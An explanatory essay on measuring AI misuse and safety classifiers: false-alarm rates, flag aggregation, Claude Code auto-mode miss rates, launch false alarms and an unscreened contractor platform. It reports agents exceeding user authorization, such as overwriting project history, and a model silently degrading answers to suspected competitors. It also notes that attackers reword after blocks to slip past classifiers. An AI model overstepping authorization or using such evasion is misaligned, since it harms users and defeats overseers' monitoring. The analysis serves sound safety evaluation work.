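At 10 million conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. A system that blocked on every alarm would interrupt at least 20 times as many harmless conversations as the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers would. If alarms only send conversations to a later review, users do not notice them.

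Blocking also gives attackers feedback. Anthropic found that using self-assessment to block answers would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can change the wording and try again. If self-assessment catches each attempt independently with a probability of 78%, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 71% chance of getting at least one past it. In an offline review, the same five attempts have a 99.9% chance of leaving at least one flag on the account for reviewers to find.

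Nobody can read 100,000 alarms a day, and harmless accounts get flagged too. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the day's flags by organization every night and sends its safety team the accounts that received several high-priority flags that day.

A detector that is weak at judging single conversations can be much better at identifying accounts if a review requires several flags. Suppose the developer reviews any account with at least three flags in a day. A harmless account with 20 conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a flag, reaches three flags on about 0.1% of days. An account with five harmful conversations that day, each with a 78% chance of a flag, reaches three about 93% of the time.

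A rule that requires three flags in a day only works if flags on harmless users are spread across many accounts. If a security professional does the same kind of work all day, and each of 20 conversations has a 10% chance of being flagged, the account gets at least three flags on 32% of days. Priority scores may help if Claude rates professional work as less urgent. The developer would still have to calibrate the rule on full days of activity from harmless accounts.

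#### What the catches show

Self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. 凤凰网 describes one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate romance and investment scams.

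These cases show that the older detectors had gaps. A developer with two detectors can use their overlap to estimate how much misuse both have missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 cases found by the old detector and 50 found by the new one, including 40 found by both. The old detector caught 40 of the new one's 50 cases, or 80%. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the old detector also caught about 80% of all misuse, so the total is about 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75 cases. The two detectors found 70 distinct cases between them, so both missed about 5. But detectors tend to miss the same cases, and when they do, the true total is higher.

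Published case studies are less suitable for such an estimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that they are the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model. That could mean that the safeguards on those models deterred misuse, that misusers preferred other models, or that detectors missed some misuse. The list of disrupted operations is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

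### Auto mode: 52 real cases and 1,000 synthetic ones

Claude Code normally asks its user to approve commands before it runs them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The classifier looks for dangerous actions by the agent, such as deleting files nobody asked it to delete, not misuse by the user. But confirmed cases of these actions are as hard to find as confirmed cases of misuse, and Anthropic has published results on both real and synthetic cases.

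Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

| | FPR, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real dangerous actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
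| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The share of misses was 17% on the 52 real cases, three times as high as on the synthetic ones. The 95% interval is about 9% to 30% for the real cases and 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic cases, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets also contain different kinds of danger. The synthetic cases are all attempts to send data somewhere it should not go, while in the real ones the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. Synthetic versions of the real cases might have been equally hard to catch.

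The 17% could also be too low. Anthropic collected the real cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. It also tuned the first stage on these same 52 cases. The 10,000 harmless actions came from its own employees, whose work may differ from customers'.

Changing the threshold might not fix most of the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

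#### Other tests of the same feature

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each at some point saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results support Axelsson's concern that frequent false alarms would make people stop paying attention.

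In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

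BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with far worse results. The test covered 253 actions from tasks that placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized ones (20%). The tasks were meant to be ambiguous, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. But miss rates for versions of this one feature ranged from 5.7% to 81%, which shows how much a recall estimate depends on who chose the examples.

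Anthropic also analyzed live sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates leave out harm in sessions the pipeline did not flag. Users may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 26 independent actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Finding out how many blocks were correct would require reviewing them.

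The feature can tolerate this many false alarms because each one causes little disruption. After a block, Claude usually finds another way to do the task, and it hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### False alarms after the Claude Fable 5 launch

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Five percent is 100 times the flag rate of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because sessions are longer than single requests and Fable 5's safeguards also covered cybersecurity. A false alarm harmed users less than a refusal would have, since a less capable model still answered, but they could lose the help they had chosen Fable 5 for.

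Some false alarms came from biology requests. In response, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. It reports that the new version flags far fewer harmless requests but still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

Retraining, unlike raising the threshold, can reduce false alarms without losing recall, because it changes which requests get high scores. CyberScoop quoted an earlier Anthropic statement, from the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that false positives had fallen tenfold since the company first described them. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, raising the threshold alone could cut the FPR from 0.38% to 0.038%, but recall would drop from 91% to 74%. A reader would need to know recall on the same examples before and after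 the change to judge such an announcement.

The old and new false positive rates are also harder to compare if the rewritten constitution permits some requests that the old one restricted, because the rates are then based on different definitions of "harmless".

Another complaint concerned a hidden safeguard. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to users suspected of building competing models. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. LeoDex adds that the change would increase false positives and that Anthropic gave no date for reducing them.

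A visible alarm may show evaders which wording to avoid, so the developer would need a lower threshold to catch the same share of them. With hidden alarms, the developer loses complaints about false alarms, because a user who gets a poor answer without explanation may blame the model. Even when alarms are visible, complaints are weak labels, because most people don't complain and some who do may be misusers. Complaints help the developer find groups of harmless requests that a detector keeps flagging, but counting them doesn't give an estimate of the false positive rate.

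### Traffic that no detector screened

A detector's recall applies only to the traffic that passes through it. If a tenth of all misuse never reaches a detector with 90% recall, the detector catches 81% of the total.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a gap in its misuse safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers blocked nothing on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags.

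Changing the threshold would not have helped, and the flag rate for the remaining traffic would have looked normal. A developer can check for such gaps by regularly sending known red-team prompts through every route to the model and confirming that each prompt produces a recorded alarm.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been dual-use.

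The review flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges. A detector that flagged 0.05% of exchanges would have flagged 500 per million, or about 66,500 in total. The strict threshold made the human review manageable, but the result depends on whether Sonnet 5 gave high scores to any real misuse, which reviewers could not test by reading the flagged transcripts.

The red-teaming transcripts deserve particular attention because a misuser hired as a red-teamer would have had an excuse for asking harmful questions. The report acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contained nothing concerning, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the rest could still be concerning. Staff could have removed that uncertainty by reading the other 348.

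Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, running without classifiers to block biological content.

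### Customers whose logs the developer cannot keep

Some customers do not let a developer store their conversations at all. After Anthropic dropped its 30-day retention rule, it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it can flag misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

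A developer can set a threshold without keeping any text, because the quantile rule uses only scores. Software in each customer's cloud could score the conversations there and report how many exceed each of several candidate thresholds. The developer would add up the counts and choose the candidate with the flag rate it wants. With a target of 0.05% and 10 million conversations, it would choose the threshold that about 5,000 conversations exceed. For an account-level threshold, the software could report each account's highest score instead.

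Developers can also set thresholds on public data. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and needed only to count alarms to check the flag rate on live traffic. But a bank's or hospital's conversations may differ greatly from a public chatbot's, so the developer would have to check the flag rate for each type of customer.

Model updates are harder because the developer has no stored conversations to re-score. The developer could run the old and new detectors on the same live conversations and keep only the two scores. If the detector is a probe, this means running both the old and new models, so the developer would probably do it for only a small sample. The customer could also keep a set of harmless prompts in its own cloud and re-score them there at each release.

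Measuring precision requires someone to read the alarms. The customer's staff could do it, and they may know who sent a request and whether that person had permission to test for security flaws, which would help with dual-use cases. But a customer that is misusing the model has a reason to dismiss correct alarms as false. The developer could test the reviewers' accuracy with synthetic conversations that have known labels, but a dishonest customer could still treat its own cases differently.

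Recall is the hardest metric to measure under this arrangement, because the customer would have to either audit tens of thousands of unflagged conversations itself or give the developer access to them.
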